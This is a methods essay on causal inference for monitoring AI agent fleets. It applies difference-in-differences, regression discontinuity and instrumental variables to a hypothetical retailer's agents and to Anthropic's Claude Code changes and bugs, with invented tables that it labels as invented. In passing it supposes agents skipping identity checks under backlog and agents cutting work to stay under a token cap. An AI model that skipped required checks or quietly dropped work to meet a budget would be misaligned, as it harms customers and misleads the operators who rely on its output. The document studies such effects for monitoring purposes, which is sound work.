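The analyst can again correct for this by stratifying by type of request and using the same weights before and after the outage. To learn how the flood affected the requests that arrived during it, the analyst should take the weights from the mix of requests during the flood. Pooling the requests from both periods can bias the result if the mix has changed, as Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*. The analyst must leave out any type of request that never appeared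 before the outage, such as refunds for canceled orders.

The flood can also affect the comparison queue. If the retailer moves agents from address changes to refunds, the agents still handling address changes have more work and may skip more checks too. Suppose this caused 0.5 of the 1.5-point rise in their skip rate. Without the flood, the skip rate in both queues would have risen by only 1.0 point, so the true effect on refunds is 2.0 points and the estimate is 0.5 points too low. The analyst should look for a comparison queue that shares no agents, tools or saved notes with the flooded one, and check that its backlog stayed normal. If the flood didn't affect the comparison queue until the third day, the first two days may still give a fair comparison.

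A model update in the same week causes trouble if it affects the two queues differently. An update that adds 1.5 points to both skip rates cancels out, but one that makes agents worse at refunds in particular does not. If the update arrived a few days after the outage, the analyst can use only the days before it. Otherwise, a third difference may help. Suppose the retailer's Canadian store has the same two queues and received the same update, but had no outage. Its refund rate rose by 1.7 points and its address-change rate by 1.2, a difference of 0.5. Subtracting this from the original estimate leaves

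1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 point.

This triple difference allows refunds and address changes to have different trends, as long as the gap between them would have changed by the same amount in both stores. It would fail if the update handled Canadian refunds differently. The simple subtraction also fails when the analyst must adjust for the type of request, or when several queues are flooded at different times and are compared with one another. Baker and colleagues point to newer estimators for those cases.

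Often the outage affects only one or two queues. A flooded queue may contain 50,000 requests, but they all went through the same week, so a new fraud rule for refunds that week would look just like an effect of the flood. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) reanalyzed 1,430 estimates from economics papers and left those with fewer than about 10 independent groups out of the main comparisons because they were likely to be unstable.

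An operator with many unaffected queues can use them to see how unusual the result is. If the outage missed 19 queues, the analyst treats each one in turn as if it had been flooded and estimates the effect in the same way. If the flood had no effect and the 20 queues are otherwise alike, the refund queue has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest estimated increase. Combining several outages that hit different queues would give stronger evidence.

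### Changes that arrive at different times

Many changes reach a fleet in stages. Suppose the retailer halves the number of agents on the refund queue in January and on the dispute queue in February, and leaves the address-change queue alone. For a long time, most economists would have analyzed this with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Y_qt = α_q + λ_t + βD_qt + ε_qt.

Here Y_qt is the skip rate of queue q in month t, α_q is a constant for each queue, λ_t is a constant for each month, and ε_qt is the unexplained remainder. D_qt is 1 if the queue is short of agents that month and 0 if not, and β is supposed to be the effect of the shortage.

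*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that β is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups and two periods. Some of these comparisons use queues that are already short of agents as the comparison group, which biases β if the effect of the shortage changes over time.

Suppose a shortage adds 1 point to the skip rate in its first month and 3 points in its second, and nothing else changes. Between January and February, the skip rate for disputes rises by 1 point as their shortage begins, and the skip rate for refunds rises by 2 points as their shortage enters its second month. Comparing disputes with refunds gives 1 − 2 = −1, as if the shortage had made agents more careful. Comparing disputes with address changes, whose rate does not change, gives the correct answer, 1 − 0 = 1. If the queues are of equal size and the records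 cover only those two months, the regression averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero.

Callaway and Sant'Anna's solution, from *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), is to estimate a separate effect for each group of queues in each month. For queues whose shortage began in month g, the effect in month t is

E[Y_t − Y_g−1 | began in month g] − E[Y_t − Y_g−1 | not yet begun by month t].

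The analyst then averages these effects, for example by how long the shortage has lasted. Queues that were short of agents from the start of the records have no "before" period, so the analyst drops them. The comparison group can be limited to queues that are never affected, or it can also include queues that will be affected later, which gives more data. Limiting it to never-affected queues is safer if the operator picked the later queues because of their recent skip rates.

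Baker and colleagues no longer recommend the two-way regression for staggered changes, though in practice it often gives a similar answer to modern methods. Hull found that switching to a modern method reversed the sign of 12.0% to 14.9% of estimates in economics, and that some of these reversals were noise. But Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, found reversals in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. The disagreements were concentrated in data where units come and go, in studies where every unit was eventually affected, and in a few papers. Agent fleets often have the first two features, since operators frequently start and stop agents and usually extend a change to the whole fleet. The modern methods are also less precise, with standard errors 30% to 61% larger on average in Proserpio's sample.

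Floods also end, so a queue can be busy, then quiet, then busy again. The simplest methods for such cases assume that a past flood has no effect on current behavior. That assumption may not hold if agents save notes for later sessions, because notes written during a flood could still affect what they do after it ends.

### Two changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's April 2026 account of the problems with Claude Code describes two changes that an analyst could study in this way. Both were changes to the harness, not to working conditions. Since their causes and dates are known, an analyst could test the method on them before using it on something less certain, such as a backlog. Anthropic's records could support the design below, but the company did not publish such an analysis.

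On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, then restored the old default on April 7. An analyst could measure how often the agent edited a file it had not recently read, and check whether the rate rose after March 4 and fell after April 7.

One possible comparison group is traffic from developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, which lets outside software call a model directly. The change did not affect them. But their agents may do quite different work, such as answering customers, and many never edit a file. Developers also change their own harnesses, and Anthropic may not know when. If frustrated users left Claude Code for the API in March, the mix of work would have changed in both groups.

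Claude Code users who had already chosen high effort would be a closer match. They used the same product for similar work, and the new default should not have changed their setting, which researchers could check in the records. People who adjust such settings may be more experienced or have harder projects, but that matters only if their behavior was also changing differently from other users'. For example, they might have started running many more sessions at once in March, as the user in Vanik and Laurenzo's audit did.

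The analyst should group users by the settings they had before March 4. Anthropic announced the change in the product and later added notices about effort. Some users switched back to high, though Anthropic reports that most kept the new default. Those who switched back may have had the hardest tasks, so moving them into the comparison group could bias the result. If they stay in the affected group, the analyst is estimating the effect of changing the default, which is probably smaller than the effect of medium effort itself.

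The restoration of the default on April 7 provides a second test. If the gap between the groups had appeared because users' projects became harder in March, it would have no reason to close on that date. Even if the default did cause the gap, it might not close completely, because code written at medium effort would still be in people's projects.

Other changes leave only about three weeks before and three weeks after the lower default for a clean comparison. On February 9, Claude Code began letting the model set the length of its reasoning, and on March 26, a bug began deleting old reasoning from idle sessions. Cherny dated the lower default to March 3, not March 4, so it would be sensible to leave out both days.

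The brevity instruction is harder to study. From April 16 to April 20, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Users who had set their own reasoning effort presumably received this instruction too, so they can't serve as the comparison group. The remaining option is API traffic, which also differs from Claude Code traffic in other ways.

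Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 on April 16, so that model has no "before" period. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the analyst would have to account for users who moved to the new model, since those who stayed may have had different work. Comparing the same users before and after would reduce this problem but not remove it, because those users chose to stay.

A difference-in-differences estimate of this change's effect can be compared with an experimental result. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and reran a set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The estimate may not match this figure, because live work differs from an evaluation and Anthropic had changed other parts of the prompt. An effect of that size would also be hard to detect in five days of varied traffic.

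Even the end date is uncertain. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who said the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The fix came with a new version of the software, so people who updated late may have kept the old prompt longer. The analyst should therefore date the change by the prompt each session actually used.

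Anthropic has since said that it will introduce changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable. Each gradual rollout would allow a comparison between those who have received the change and those who haven't yet. If Anthropic chose at random who received a change first, the rollout would be an experiment.

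## What can be learned from a cutoff, such as a timeout or a priority score?

Many harnesses change an agent's conditions when a number crosses a threshold, such as an hour of idle time or a priority score of 80. Cases just below the threshold are nearly the same as cases just above it, so if behavior jumps there, the change in conditions is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison regression discontinuity. It can fail if something else changes at the threshold, or if people or agents can choose which side they end up on. It also measures the effect only for cases near the threshold.

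### Two sides of a priority score

Suppose the retailer's software gives each refund request a priority score from 0 to 100. Requests that score 80 or more go to a fast queue, where the system prompt tells agents to reply within two minutes. A request that scores 80.1 is much like one that scores 79.9, so if agents skip the identity check on 4% of requests just below 80 and 6% of those just above, the fast queue probably causes the difference. Comparing all the requests in the fast queue with all the others would be misleading, because urgent requests may involve angrier customers or more money.

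The method needs a score, a cutoff and a condition that changes at the cutoff, as Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) explain in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Their main example compares Turkish municipalities where an Islamic party narrowly won the 1994 mayoral election with those where it narrowly lost. The score, also called the running variable, is the party's margin of victory, and the cutoff is zero.

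With X for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the outcome, the effect is

lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x].

The first term is the value the average outcome approaches as the score falls to the cutoff, and the second is the value it approaches as the score rises to the cutoff. The difference equals the average effect at the cutoff if the averages of both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), are continuous there. In the example, this requires that without the fast queue, the skip rate would not have jumped at a score of 80.

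### Fitting a line on each side

Few requests score almost exactly 80, so the analyst has to use some that are further away, which can exaggerate the jump. Suppose the skip rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every point of priority and jumps by 2.0 percentage points at 80. If it averages 3.5% for scores from 70 to 80, it averages 6.5% for scores from 80 to 90. The difference is 3.0 percentage points, of which 1.0 comes from the gradual rise.

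Local linear regression corrects for the slope. The analyst fits a separate straight line on each side of the cutoff, using only cases within a distance h, called the bandwidth. On each side, the software chooses a and b to minimize

Σ K((Xᵢ − c)/h) × (Yᵢ − a − b(Xᵢ − c))²,

where K is a weight that usually gives more influence to cases near the cutoff. The value a is the height of the line at the cutoff, so the estimated effect is a from the upper side minus a from the lower side.

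*Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) calls the bandwidth the key parameter. A wide bandwidth includes more data, but if the true relationship is curved, a straight line will fit it badly and the curve can look like a jump. A narrow bandwidth reduces this risk but leaves fewer cases. Higher-order curves are usually a poor solution because they behave erratically at the edge of the data, where the analyst needs the estimate. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends straight lines by default. Choosing the bandwidth with a formula makes it harder for analysts to keep trying values until they get the result they want.

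The method needs much more data than a simple comparison of two groups, which takes about 1,900 requests per group to detect a rise from 4% to 6%. Estimating the height of a line where it ends at the cutoff takes about four times as many if the scores are evenly spread and every case has equal weight. The retailer would therefore need about 7,400 requests within the bandwidth on each side of the cutoff.

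### Cutoffs in agent systems

Agent software contains many thresholds that could serve as cutoffs:

- **Idle time.** Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code describes a prompt that encourages users to clear the conversation if they return after 75 minutes or more.
- **Context length.** The limit that triggers compaction is one such cutoff. Claude Code also drops the oldest images when a request would contain too many, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.
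- **Saved notes.** Claude Code cuts off the index of its memory file after 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, so an agent with slightly more than that starts work without some of it.
- **Timeouts and retry caps.** Claude Code abandons a stalled response after five minutes without data and tries again in a different way. In April 2026, Anthropic capped some retries but removed the cap a day later, because it led to more outright failures when the servers were overloaded.
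- **Step limits.** In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), agents could take at most 100 steps, and each tool call could last at most 180 seconds.
- **Priority and risk scores.** A company's software may use these to send a ticket to a particular queue, a stronger model or a person.

Some cutoffs are more useful than others. A tool timeout leaves later behavior to study because the agent continues without the result, whereas a step limit that ends the session does not. Retry caps are harder to use because failures are counted in whole numbers. If the harness gives up after three failures, a session with four may differ a lot from a session with three. Idle time can take almost any value, so it suits the method better.

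### The idle-session bug

A Claude Code bug that lasted from March 26 to April 10, 2026, had a clear cutoff of one hour of idle time, after which it deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning. Anthropic reports that if the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The company had intended to clear old reasoning only once, when the user came back.

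An analyst with access to Anthropic's records could use idle time as the score, measured as the length of the first break of more than 30 minutes in each session. The outcome would be the share of the agent's edits in the first half hour after the user returned that were to files it had not recently read. That window is too short to contain another hour-long break.

No one seems to have published such an analysis, so these figures are invented:

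| Period | Break just under an hour | Break just over an hour | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bug | 12% | 13% | 1 point |
| During the bug | 12% | 19% | 7 points |

The 1-point jump before March 26 shows that something else also happens at an hour. The analyst can subtract it:

(19 − 12) − (13 − 12) = 6 percentage points.

Economists call this a difference in discontinuities. In *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data*, Leventer and Nevo (2024) prove that the observed jump equals the effect plus any jump that would have occurred anyway. Their example is a 2001 reform in Italy, after which only municipalities with more than 5,000 people had to meet a fiscal target. Mayors' salaries also change at 5,000, so simply comparing municipalities on either side of the cutoff would mix the effects of the target and the salary. Data from 1999 and 2000,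 when every municipality had a target, help to separate these effects.

The subtraction works only if the other influences at the cutoff have the same effect in both periods, an assumption that Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024) set out in *Difference-in-Discontinuities*. The Italian data contradicted it, so Leventer and Nevo assumed instead that the unwanted jump changed steadily over time. The analyst of the bug could likewise use several earlier periods to estimate a trend. If the jump was zero in early March and 1 point in late March, a steady trend would predict 2 points during the bug, and the estimated effect would be 5 points instead of 6.

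Changes that apply to every session are less of a problem. For example, Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort affected sessions on both sides of the hour, so it couldn't create a jump by itself.

### When only some sessions have the bug

A regression discontinuity is sharp if every case past the cutoff meets the new condition, and fuzzy if only some do. The bug calls for the fuzzy version. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which also made it harder for Anthropic to find. The fuzzy estimate divides the jump in behavior by the jump in exposure. If the bug was active in 40% of sessions just past the hour and in none just below it, the effect where it was active is

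6 / 0.40 = 15 percentage points.

Galindo-Silva, Somé and Tchuente (2018), in *Does Obamacare Care?*, warn that calculating a fuzzy estimate for each period and then subtracting one from the other can give a biased answer if the jumps in exposure differ. Suppose every session past the hour was slower and more expensive to resume, and this caused the original 1-point jump. Subtracting before dividing gives the correct answer, (7 − 1)/0.40 = 15 points, whereas dividing first would give 7/0.40 − 1/1.00 = 16.5 points.

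Sessions that had the bug probably involved different work from sessions that didn't. The bug was more common in products other than the command line, and people may use those products for other tasks. Comparing the two groups directly would be simpler, but the difference in work could affect the result.

The sessions that escaped the bug are still useful as a check. If the records show which sessions had the display change before the break began, the analyst can measure the jump in those sessions separately. It should be about 1 point, compared with about 16 in the other sessions. A much larger jump in the sessions that escaped would mean that something other than the bug had changed at the hour.

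Dividing by 0.40 also widens the margin of error. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference, the analyst would need about 4,200 edits in each of the four groups, and more if edits in the same session tend to be alike. The 95% margin of error would then be about 4.2 points before the division and 10.5 after it, so the effect could be anywhere from 4.5 to 25.5 points.

### What else happens after an hour?

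When a user sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation again. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache. For subscribers, the main conversation's cache normally expires after an hour without activity. In a Hacker News discussion started by 6keZbCECT2uB, Boris Cherny wrote that if a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour, the servers have to cache all of it again, which could use up a significant part of the user's usage limit.

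A user who returns after 61 minutes therefore gets a slower and more expensive first reply than one who returns after 59, and may respond by giving the agent less to do. The subtraction removes this effect if users reacted the same way before and during the bug. Customers who pay through an API key may offer a cleaner test, if the bug affected them, because their cache expires after five minutes by default. Resuming after an hour costs them no more than after 50 minutes.

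The prompt that encourages users to clear old conversations is harder to deal with because it first appeared in the March 26 version, released on the same day as the bug, so the jump from earlier weeks doesn't include its effect. According to barazany.dev's *The 5-Hour Quota, Boris's Tweet, and What the Source Code Actually Reveals*, the prompt appears only after 75 minutes, in conversations of at least 100,000 tokens. Some users see a dialog they must answer, and others see only a one-line hint. The analyst can avoid this problem by using a bandwidth of less than 15 minutes or by studying only conversations under 100,000 tokens. Anyone who repeats the analysis on newer data should also check for the "Resume this conversation?" dialog described in Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, since it can appear after a long break.

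The intended change also began on March 26, so the 6 points combine the effects of clearing old reasoning once and clearing it on every turn. If Anthropic kept clearing reasoning once after it fixed the bug on April 10, the jump in later weeks would show how much of the effect came from the single clearing.

Some of the effect may have come through the users. Anthropic believes the bug made usage limits run out faster, because each request with deleted reasoning missed the cache. Users who were running out may have given shorter instructions or stopped early. Any such change in their behavior belongs in the estimate because the bug caused it, but the 15 points would not measure the effect of the missing reasoning alone on the agent.

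### Can users choose their side?

Users have some control over how long a session stays idle, which is acceptable if that control is imprecise. The comparison is no longer valid if, for example, careful users with long sessions deliberately return after 58 minutes to avoid the cost of an expired cache.

People do plan around such deadlines. Zivtech's *The idle-autosave timeline* describes a tool that summarizes the session after four minutes of inactivity, one minute before a five-minute cache expires. But several users in the Hacker News discussion had not known that a break could raise costs, so few people may have timed their work carefully around the hour.

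If users timed their returns to beat the cutoff, sessions would bunch just before it. The analyst can count the sessions at each length of break and test for a sudden drop at the cutoff. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) introduces one suitable test. If 900 sessions had breaks of 55 to 60 minutes and only 600 had breaks of 60 to 65, some users were probably returning before the cache expired. A pile-up just after the hour could have another cause, such as hour-long meetings, in which case it should also appear among users whose cache expires after five minutes.

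Even without bunching, the two groups may differ. The analyst should check whether anything fixed before the break, such as the length of the conversation, the model or the type of project, jumps at the one-hour mark. The best check is the share of the agent's edits before the break that were to files it hadn't read. The bug couldn't have affected those edits, so a jump would show that the two groups already differed.

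The analyst can also test for jumps at false cutoffs, where nothing in the software changes. One test could look for a jump at 50 minutes using only breaks of less than an hour, and another at 68 minutes using only breaks of between 60 and 75 minutes. Jumps as large as the one at an hour would suggest that the lines fit the data badly.

Finally, the analyst can repeat the calculation without breaks of 58 to 62 minutes. These breaks are the easiest to time deliberately, and small differences between clocks could put them on the wrong side of the cutoff. But leaving them out makes the estimate depend more on the fitted straight lines.

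### When the agent's behavior moves the score

The compaction limit may be usable as a cutoff even though agents that write long messages fill their context faster and reach it sooner. If the limit is 160,000 tokens, agents in sessions with 159,000 and 161,000 tokens are probably equally wordy.

The bigger problem is that sessions that reach the limit may differ from those that don't. Suppose the analyst compares sessions that ended just below the limit with sessions that went past it. Most agents in the first group had finished their task, while those in the second were still working, perhaps because the task was harder. The second group might therefore skip more checks even if compaction had no effect.

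A better comparison would look at sessions at the same point, such as the 100th step, and use the total number of tokens up to then as the score. Of the sessions near the limit of 160,000 tokens, only those just over it would have recently gone through compaction. Tool results vary in length, so an agent would find it hard to control its exact total. But the sessions just under the limit will soon cross it too, so this comparison can show only what happens in the next few steps.

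An agent that knows about a limit may also try to stay below it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), researchers told some coding agents how many tokens they had left before a cap, and warned some of these agents that exceeding it would end the attempt. Such an agent could skip a file or shorten its replies to stay under the cap. Sessions would then bunch just below it, and those would be the sessions where the agent had taken these shortcuts.

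Operators can avoid most of these problems by testing copies of the same session with different compaction limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends running the same tasks repeatedly at each of several context sizes, to avoid confusing the effect of a long context with that of a harder task.

### Dates as cutoffs

Using March 26 as the cutoff and time as the score would give much weaker evidence than using an hour of idle time as the cutoff. The version of Claude Code released that day included dozens of other changes, such as a limit on the length of some tool descriptions, and any of them could have affected how the agent worked. Users also installed that version at different times.

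Narrowing the bandwidth doesn't solve the problem, because the other changes began on the same date. It also leaves only a few days to compare. March 26 was a Thursday, so a two-day bandwidth would compare Tuesday and Wednesday with Thursday and Friday, when people may do different work. A slow server or some other disruption may also affect all the sessions on one day. When the score is idle time instead of the date, sessions from every day appear on both sides of the cutoff.

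### Sessions far from the cutoff

The 15-point estimate applies to sessions idle for about an hour, but many breaks are much longer. Willison often leaves Claude Code sessions for a day or more, and estimates spending more time in those sessions than in recently started ones.

The effect could be larger after a day, because users may have forgotten the plan and rely more on the agent to remember it. It could also be smaller if they explain the task again when they return. Data from around the one-hour mark can't show which is true.

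An analyst could instead compare day-old sessions before and during the bug, using sessions with only short breaks as a comparison group. But this difference-in-differences design depends on parallel trends. Leventer and Nevo argue that this is usually a much stronger assumption, because it covers cases far from the cutoff as well as those next to it.

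## Can chance in routing and sampling stand in for an experiment?

Chance can stand in for an experiment when it helps decide which condition an agent meets and affects the agent's behavior in no other way. For example, a dispatcher that picks between two pools of agents at random provides much of what an experiment would, and the evidence isn't limited to cases near a cutoff. Operators can also use the randomness in model-written text if they save a sample of what the model could have written instead. Comparing runs that happened to succeed with runs that happened to fail is less informative, because the same chance event can change both an agent's behavior and its result.

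### A dispatcher that picks at random

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether agents skip more identity checks once they have a long history, meaning more than 50 requests in the current session. Comparing agents with long and short histories could mislead, because they may handle different work. But the retailer has a main pool and an overflow pool, and when both have a free agent, the dispatcher chooses between them at random. Agents in the overflow pool restart less often, so more of them have long histories:

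| | Main pool | Overflow pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach an agent with a long history | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Requests with a skipped check | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 point |

Going to the overflow pool raises the skip rate by 1.0 point, but it changes the agent's history for only half of the requests. The estimated effect of a long history is therefore

1.0 / 0.50 = 2 percentage points.

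Economists call the pool an instrumental variable, or instrument. Let Z be 1 for the overflow pool and 0 for the main pool, and let D be 1 if the agent has a long history. The estimate is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]).

The fuzzy estimate for Claude Code's idle-session bug used the same division, with the one-hour cutoff as the instrument.

The division works because the pool changes which kind of agent a request reaches for only some requests. In the simplest case, 20% would reach an agent with a long history in either pool, 30% would reach one with a short history in either pool, and the pool would determine which kind the other 50% reach. If the pool matters only through history, it makes no difference to the first two groups. The whole 1.0-point rise then comes from the remaining half, so the rise among them must be 2 points.

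### When the division gives a wrong answer

The dispatcher's choice has to be random. If the dispatcher used the overflow pool only when the main pool was full, the overflow requests would come from busier hours. The retailer should therefore include only requests that arrived when both pools had a free agent.

The pool must also affect skipped checks only through the agent's history. Suppose the overflow pool has a slower identity-lookup tool, which adds 0.4 points to its skip rate. Only 0.6 points then come from history, and the true effect is 1.2 points, not 2. The analyst can look for such problems in requests whose agent always has a short history. For example, if password resets start a new agent in both pools, the skip rate for resets should be the same in both. A difference would point to the tool or some other difference between the pools.

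Finally, the overflow pool must not give some requests an agent with a shorter history. Suppose requests in French go to a long-running agent in the main pool but to a fresh one in the overflow pool. If 10% of requests are like this and the overflow pool lengthens the history for 60%, the difference is still 50 points. But if a long history adds 2 points to the skip rate for the 60% and 8 points for the French requests, the estimate is

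(0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 8) / 0.5 = 0.8 points,

which is less than the effect on either group.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the 2 points apply only to requests for which the pool determines the agent's history. A long history could have a different effect on requests that always go to long-running agents.

The method also needs more data than an experiment that assigns history directly. The retailer would need about 5,300 requests in each pool to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.0-point difference. If it could assign long and short histories at random, about 1,400 per group would be enough. A weak instrument needs even more data and also magnifies small biases. If the overflow pool raised the share of long histories by only 2 points, a slow tool that added 0.1 points to the skip rate would add 5 points to the estimated effect.

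Operators can also create an instrument with a system prompt. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that promotes friendliness, which makes responses friendlier on average but not in every case. In a random half of sessions, the retailer could tell its supervisor program to explain why it rejects work. The estimate would be wrong if this instruction also made the supervisor reject less work.

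### The routing fault of 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic accidentally began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens, and users whose requests went there got worse responses. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

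This was a fault in the service rather than a working condition, but it shows what an analyst would have to check before treating a routing accident as random. Within one platform and one short period, chance may have decided which new conversations went to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not explain how the router picked them, so the analyst would need to test whether the choice was random, for example by comparing the length and subject of the first messages in misrouted conversations with those in the rest.

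The fault was not random across platforms. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Comparing dates is also a problem, because two other bugs overlapped with this one. One of them, which affected only Anthropic's own platform, corrupted some Sonnet 4 responses between August 25 and September 2, sometimes inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text.

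Server load could also have affected which requests went to the wrong server. *The Session Affinity Your Provider Load Balancer Quietly Ignored* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that when a server is short of capacity, the provider's load balancer commonly sends the request to another one. If that contributed to the fault, affected requests came disproportionately from busy times, when users may also have been doing different work. Comparing requests from the same few minutes would reduce this problem.

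About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Comparing them with the other 70% would be a mistake, because heavier users had more chances to be affected. If each session had a 0.8% chance of starting on a wrong server, someone with 10 sessions would have about an 8% chance of starting on one at least once, and someone with 100 sessions would have a 55% chance.

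The routing was also "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. A user who got a bad response might give up or ask for corrections, which would change how many later requests went to that server. The analyst should therefore group sessions by where their first request went and count each session once.

The first server may not be a valid instrument for the share of the session spent on wrong servers, because it can affect behavior without changing that share. A bad first response stays in the conversation even if later requests go to the right server. It would be safer to report the effect of starting on a wrong server, without dividing it by the effect on the share.

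No one seems to have published such an analysis. At the initial 0.8%, Anthropic would have needed records of almost a million sessions to detect a rise in the rate of some error from 2% to 2.5%, which may have been feasible. Its ordinary evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, but this comparison would need only server labels and automatic error counts.

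A company that rents a model usually can't see which server answered a request. One clue is the number of tokens read from the cache, which drops to zero when a different server takes over a conversation, according to tianpan.co. But the number can also drop to zero because the cache expired, so a drop doesn't prove that the server changed.

### Saving what a model could have written

A model picks its words partly at random, which provides another source of chance besides routing. Athey and colleagues use this randomness to study how content affects the people who see it, such as whether factual chatbot responses keep users engaged. Simply comparing users who received more factual responses with those who received fewer could mislead, because users with homework questions may receive more facts and also stay longer for other reasons.

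They propose logging two extra things for each response: at least one alternative that the user could have seen but didn't, and how likely the alternative was relative to the response shown. Each interaction then becomes what they call a micro experiment, with a single participant. Let V be 1 if the response shown has the feature of interest, and let V′ be the same for the alternative. If the two were equally likely, the estimate is

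E[Y | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V′ = 1].

Both averages cover users for whom the model produced one response of each kind, and chance decided which one each user saw, so the comparison is fair even if nobody recorded why the model wrote those responses.

To apply this to a fleet, an operator would have to put the agent in the user's place and study text that another model writes for it. Suppose the retailer's supervisor program is a language model that sometimes explains why it rejects an agent's work and sometimes doesn't. Each time, the harness has it write two independent drafts from the same context, sends the first and saves the second. The outcome is whether the agent skips the identity check on its next request. Here are some invented results for 10,000 rejections:

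| Drafts | Rejections | Skip rate after an explained rejection | Skip rate after an unexplained rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explain | 3,000 | 2.0% | – |
| One explains | 4,000 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Neither explains | 3,000 | – | 8.0% |

Only the middle row contains experiments. Either draft was equally likely to come first, so about 2,000 agents got an explanation and about 2,000 did not, and leaving out the explanation raised the skip rate by 1.5 points. If the analyst ignored the saved drafts and compared all the agents, the skip rates would be 2.4% with an explanation and 6.6% without one, a gap of 4.2 points. Most of that gap arises because the supervisor tends to leave out explanations in cases where agents skip more checks anyway.

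If a program chose between the drafts, it might not send each with equal probability. If it sent an explained draft 80% of the time and an unexplained one 20% of the time, the analyst would weight the explained cases by 1/0.8 and the unexplained cases by 1/0.2, as with propensity scores. Cases in which one draft was almost certain to be sent contain little information, and Athey and colleagues recommend dropping them.

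If the harness didn't save a second draft, the operator could produce one later by running the supervisor again on the same context. This works only with the same model version, prompt and sampling temperature (the setting for how random the model's choices are). The operator can check that the reruns match the original behavior by comparing them with the original messages. Among cases where 30% of reruns contain an explanation, about 30% of the original messages should contain one.

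The 1.5-point estimate is for unexplained rejections as this supervisor writes them, so it does not isolate the effect of omitting the explanation. If those messages are also shorter or ruder, the estimate includes the effect of that too. It may still be the right figure for a retailer deciding whether to steer the supervisor toward the explained drafts it already writes.

A fleet also poses problems that a single chatbot response does not. Queue length isn't sampled from a model, so this method can't measure the effect of a backlog. In a long session, one rejection can change the agent's work and therefore the chance of a later unexplained rejection. Athey and colleagues set aside data in which assignment probabilities depend on earlier events. An operator could use only the first rejection in each session, but measuring the effect of a series of rejections would require randomizing at several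 steps within a session.

### Successful and failed runs of the same model

Chance can also make one run succeed and another fail. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, calls this a natural experiment. In the data, 22 models attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. In 515 model-task combinations, or 22.5% of those with three runs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Comparing runs within each combination rules out differences in the model or the task as explanations for the outcome.

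Lee compared the tools agents used in these runs with the usual tools for each task, meaning those that appeared in more than half of successful runs by other model families. The similarity score is the number of tools on both lists divided by the number on either list. Across the 488 combinations with enough data, the score was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. Lee concludes that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure.

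The comparison doesn't establish that the choice of tools affected success. The randomness in a model's word choices is plausibly unrelated to anything else that affects a run, as Lee argues, but it can change more than the choice of tools. An agent might misread a date in a file by chance, and that error might lead it both to use unusual tools and to submit the wrong answer. In instrumental-variable terms, chance would then have affected success by a path other than the choice of tools. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could have caused both the choice of tools and the success.

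Failure could also come first. An agent whose usual tool returns an error may try others, and one that gives up early never reaches the last tools a task requires. The timing fits these explanations, since the gap in similarity grew from close to zero a tenth of the way through the runs to 0.012 halfway through and 0.039 at the end. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift and against an early wrong turn. But the score covers only tool names, so it would miss an early mistake in the inputs the agent gave a tool.

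Lee also found that after an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. This compares calls within the same run, so the increase isn't just due to differences between good and bad runs. But some parts of a task may need several unusual tools in a row, even if using one doesn't lead to the next.

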